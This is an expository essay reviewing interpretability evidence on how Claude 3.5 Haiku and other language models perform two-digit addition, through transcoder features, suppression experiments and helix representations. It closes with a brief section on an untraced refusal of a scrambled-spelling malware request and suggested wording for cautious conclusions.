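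Several of the gaps would be easy to fill. For example, running the replacement model on the whole grid without its stored errors would take only 10,000 short runs and would show whether its features alone are accurate enough to do the addition.

### Experiments on a single sum

Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original network by reversing their contributions. (Their text gives the strength as −1, but their chart label gives −2.) Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 or 9 reduced activity all along the last-digit path and left the rough path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number reduced activity along the rough path and left the last-digit path mostly intact.

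This is the best evidence that the paths are separate. The direct effect of "ends in 6" on the 6 + 9 feature was almost certain to appear, so the drop in the later sum features is a better test.

The answers changed in ways that fit the graph. When the researchers suppressed the 6 + 9 features, the model's output spread over a range of about five numbers, as we would expect if the rough path had narrowed the sum and the last digit was no longer available to pick out one number. Suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, and suppressing "ends in 9" changed it to 91, so the tens digit did not change in either case.

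The 98 is weak evidence that the network used the 9 twice, even though 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against taking such patterns seriously. The 98 doesn't rule out carrying either, since a person who misread 36 as 39 and added in columns would also get 98. The features for a sum of about 92 stayed active when the last-digit path was suppressed. This is better evidence against carrying, because it suggests that those features don't depend on a result from the ones column.

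Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams account for. The diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that indicate a maths problem. The experiments therefore support the claim that the two paths are part of how Haiku gets 95, but other parts of the network may also contribute.

### From one sum to the whole grid

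Addition is unusually easy to assess because, unlike with acronyms, a researcher can list every prompt in the range. An operand plot shows every prompt on the grid for which a feature is active at the "=" token, so the feature's label can be tested on every case. If the label "6 + 9" is right, the feature should be active on 16+89 and inactive on 37+58, although both sums end in 5.

Even here, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled features only from the texts on which they were most active. They mistook a 6 + 9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of what came next in those texts, which would have placed it one step too late in the computation. They mixed up features that measure size at different levels of precision, and they struggled to tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or whether those inputs were just common in the texts. The operand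 plots exposed these errors, but most subjects have no such plot.

An operand plot shows when a feature is active, but not what it does. To see how the features connect across the grid, Ameisen and colleagues calculated weights between them that don't depend on the prompt. The weight from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$V_{st} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell} \mathbf{W}_{dec}^{s,\ell},\ \mathbf{W}_{enc}^{t} \right\rangle,$$

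where the sum adds up everything $s$ writes to the layers before $t$ reads the stream, and the brackets measure how far this lines up with the direction to which $t$ responds. The weights fit a general version of the graph for 36+59. The 6 + 9 feature has connections to features for sums ending in 15, 25 and so on, as well as 95. The feature for sums ending in 5 also receives input from lookup-table features such as 8 + 7 and 4 + 1.

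This regularity is encouraging, but both vectors in the formula belong to the transcoder, so the weights show only that the surrogate has a consistent method for the whole grid, which the network may not share. The weights also leave out influence that passes through attention heads, and they can connect features that never work together. In the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of even the very largest positive weights linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums.

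The experiments inside the network cover one of the 10,000 sums, 36+59, and it isn't typical. Its last digits add up to more than 9, so ordinary column addition needs a carry, and its total is below 100. Only 2,025 sums on the grid have both properties.

A researcher could repeat the suppression experiments on 25 sums of each of the four kinds, suppressing the same feature groups at the same strengths wherever those features are active. If the broader claim is right, suppressing the rough-size features should produce wrong answers that still end in the correct digit, and suppressing the last-digit features should produce wrong answers close to the correct sum.

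### A table or a clock

At about the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) published an independent account of addition, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, the same range as Haiku's grid. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the models represent numbers. They found that the residual stream for a number $a$ is close to a linear function of

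$$a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Each $T$ places the number on a circle, where its position repeats every $T$ units. The circles and the straight line for $a$ itself together form a kind of helix. On their account, the models add by rotating around these circles, like the hand of a clock.

On the circle with $T = 10$, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. After removing full turns, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing another full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. On the circle with $T = 100$, each unit is 3.6 degrees. The two numbers are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum, 342, is the position of 95. An error of 15 degrees would shift the result on this circle by about four units, but on the circle with $T = 10$ it would still leave 5 as the nearest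 digit. The first circle is therefore suited to finding the last digit, and the second to finding the rough size of the sum.

A test of whether GPT-J uses the helix replaced the model's representation of the first number in a sum with the fitted helix for a different number. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.21. Inserting the model's real representation of the different number raised it by 8.34, and inserting a fitted polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09.

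The two accounts broadly agree that the model computes exact information about the last digit and rougher information about size, then combines them. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock method, though some features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a description in terms of circles. This agreement makes the account of Haiku more plausible but can't confirm it, because the studies examined different networks.

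The evidence does not settle whether the model gets the final digit 5 from 6 and 9 through a lookup table or a rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, but they could not isolate this calculation. The lookup-table features in Haiku describe the same step, but a transcoder might well produce them even if the network uses a rotation, because the sparsity penalty favours lookup tables. Shi and colleagues likewise use the addition example to show how finely transcoder features can divide a computation.

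Researchers disagree more widely about how to describe arithmetic in language models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most earlier work into evidence for algorithms, including the clock, and evidence for a "bag of heuristics". That phrase comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), which classifies individual neurons by rules such as whether the result falls in a certain range. Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics among Haiku's features and traced how they build on one another, so their account has something in common with both views.

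*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the missing step in Llama-3.1-8B. It identifies 28 neurons in one MLP, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons, that take part in addition. The neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle of a particular period. This looks more like a rotation shared by all sums than a table with an entry for each pair of digits.

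A similar test on Haiku would switch off the neurons that write most of the 6 + 9 feature's output. If only sums with those last digits go wrong, the table is probably real. If 47 + 58 and 23 + 34 go wrong too, the transcoder has probably divided a shared mechanism into many entries.

### Addition in other settings

The same 28 neurons in Llama also help answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. To test directly whether one mechanism serves several tasks, they copied part of the model's internal state from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Such copying gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

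The evidence for Haiku is more limited. Researchers at Anthropic found that the 6 + 9 feature was active on, among other texts, a list of academic citations. One was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume number is the number of years since 1959, so the next token should complete the year 1995. When they replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku reuses the feature in at least one task that doesn't look like a sum.

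But the researchers found this example by searching where the feature was already active, so the example can't show how often Haiku adds without the feature. A fair test would start from a varied sample of tasks that need addition, including some with prices, dates, decimals and longer numbers, and check how often the same features take part.

### A refusal that could not be traced

A graph sometimes supports few conclusions. In the graph for a malware request in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the request was an error node. Features related to refusal were active where Haiku's reply began, but the graph did not show what had activated them.

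Labels are also harder to check here than in addition, because no grid can cover every disguised request. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the kind of labelling mistakes they made in addition are much worse for dozens of slightly different refusal features. Suppressing those features could show whether they cause the refusal, but not what in the request activated them.

Haiku might have deciphered the request and recognized it as harmful, or it might have reacted to the strange spelling. A developer would want to know which, because a model that reacts only to spelling could miss a harmful request that is better disguised. The simplest test, which needs no surrogate, is to scramble some harmless requests in the same way and see whether Haiku refuses those too.

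### Wording the conclusions

For the single sum, a careful report could print:

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the sum's last digit and its approximate size along largely separate paths. Experiments on the network with its attention patterns held fixed support this, but they do not establish how the model gets the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9, or whether other paths contribute.

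For the grid, it would have to be more cautious about the mechanism:

Haiku correctly answers all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. The transcoder has features for last digits and rough sizes across this whole range, and its weights connect them in a regular pattern. Haiku may use the same two paths for every sum, but the published experiments inside the network cover only one.

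For addition in general, the evidence supports much less:

Haiku uses the same feature for 6 + 9 in a plain sum and in predicting the year of a journal volume. How it adds in most other settings is unknown.

And for the disguised request:

> When Haiku refused, features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. What activated them is unknown.
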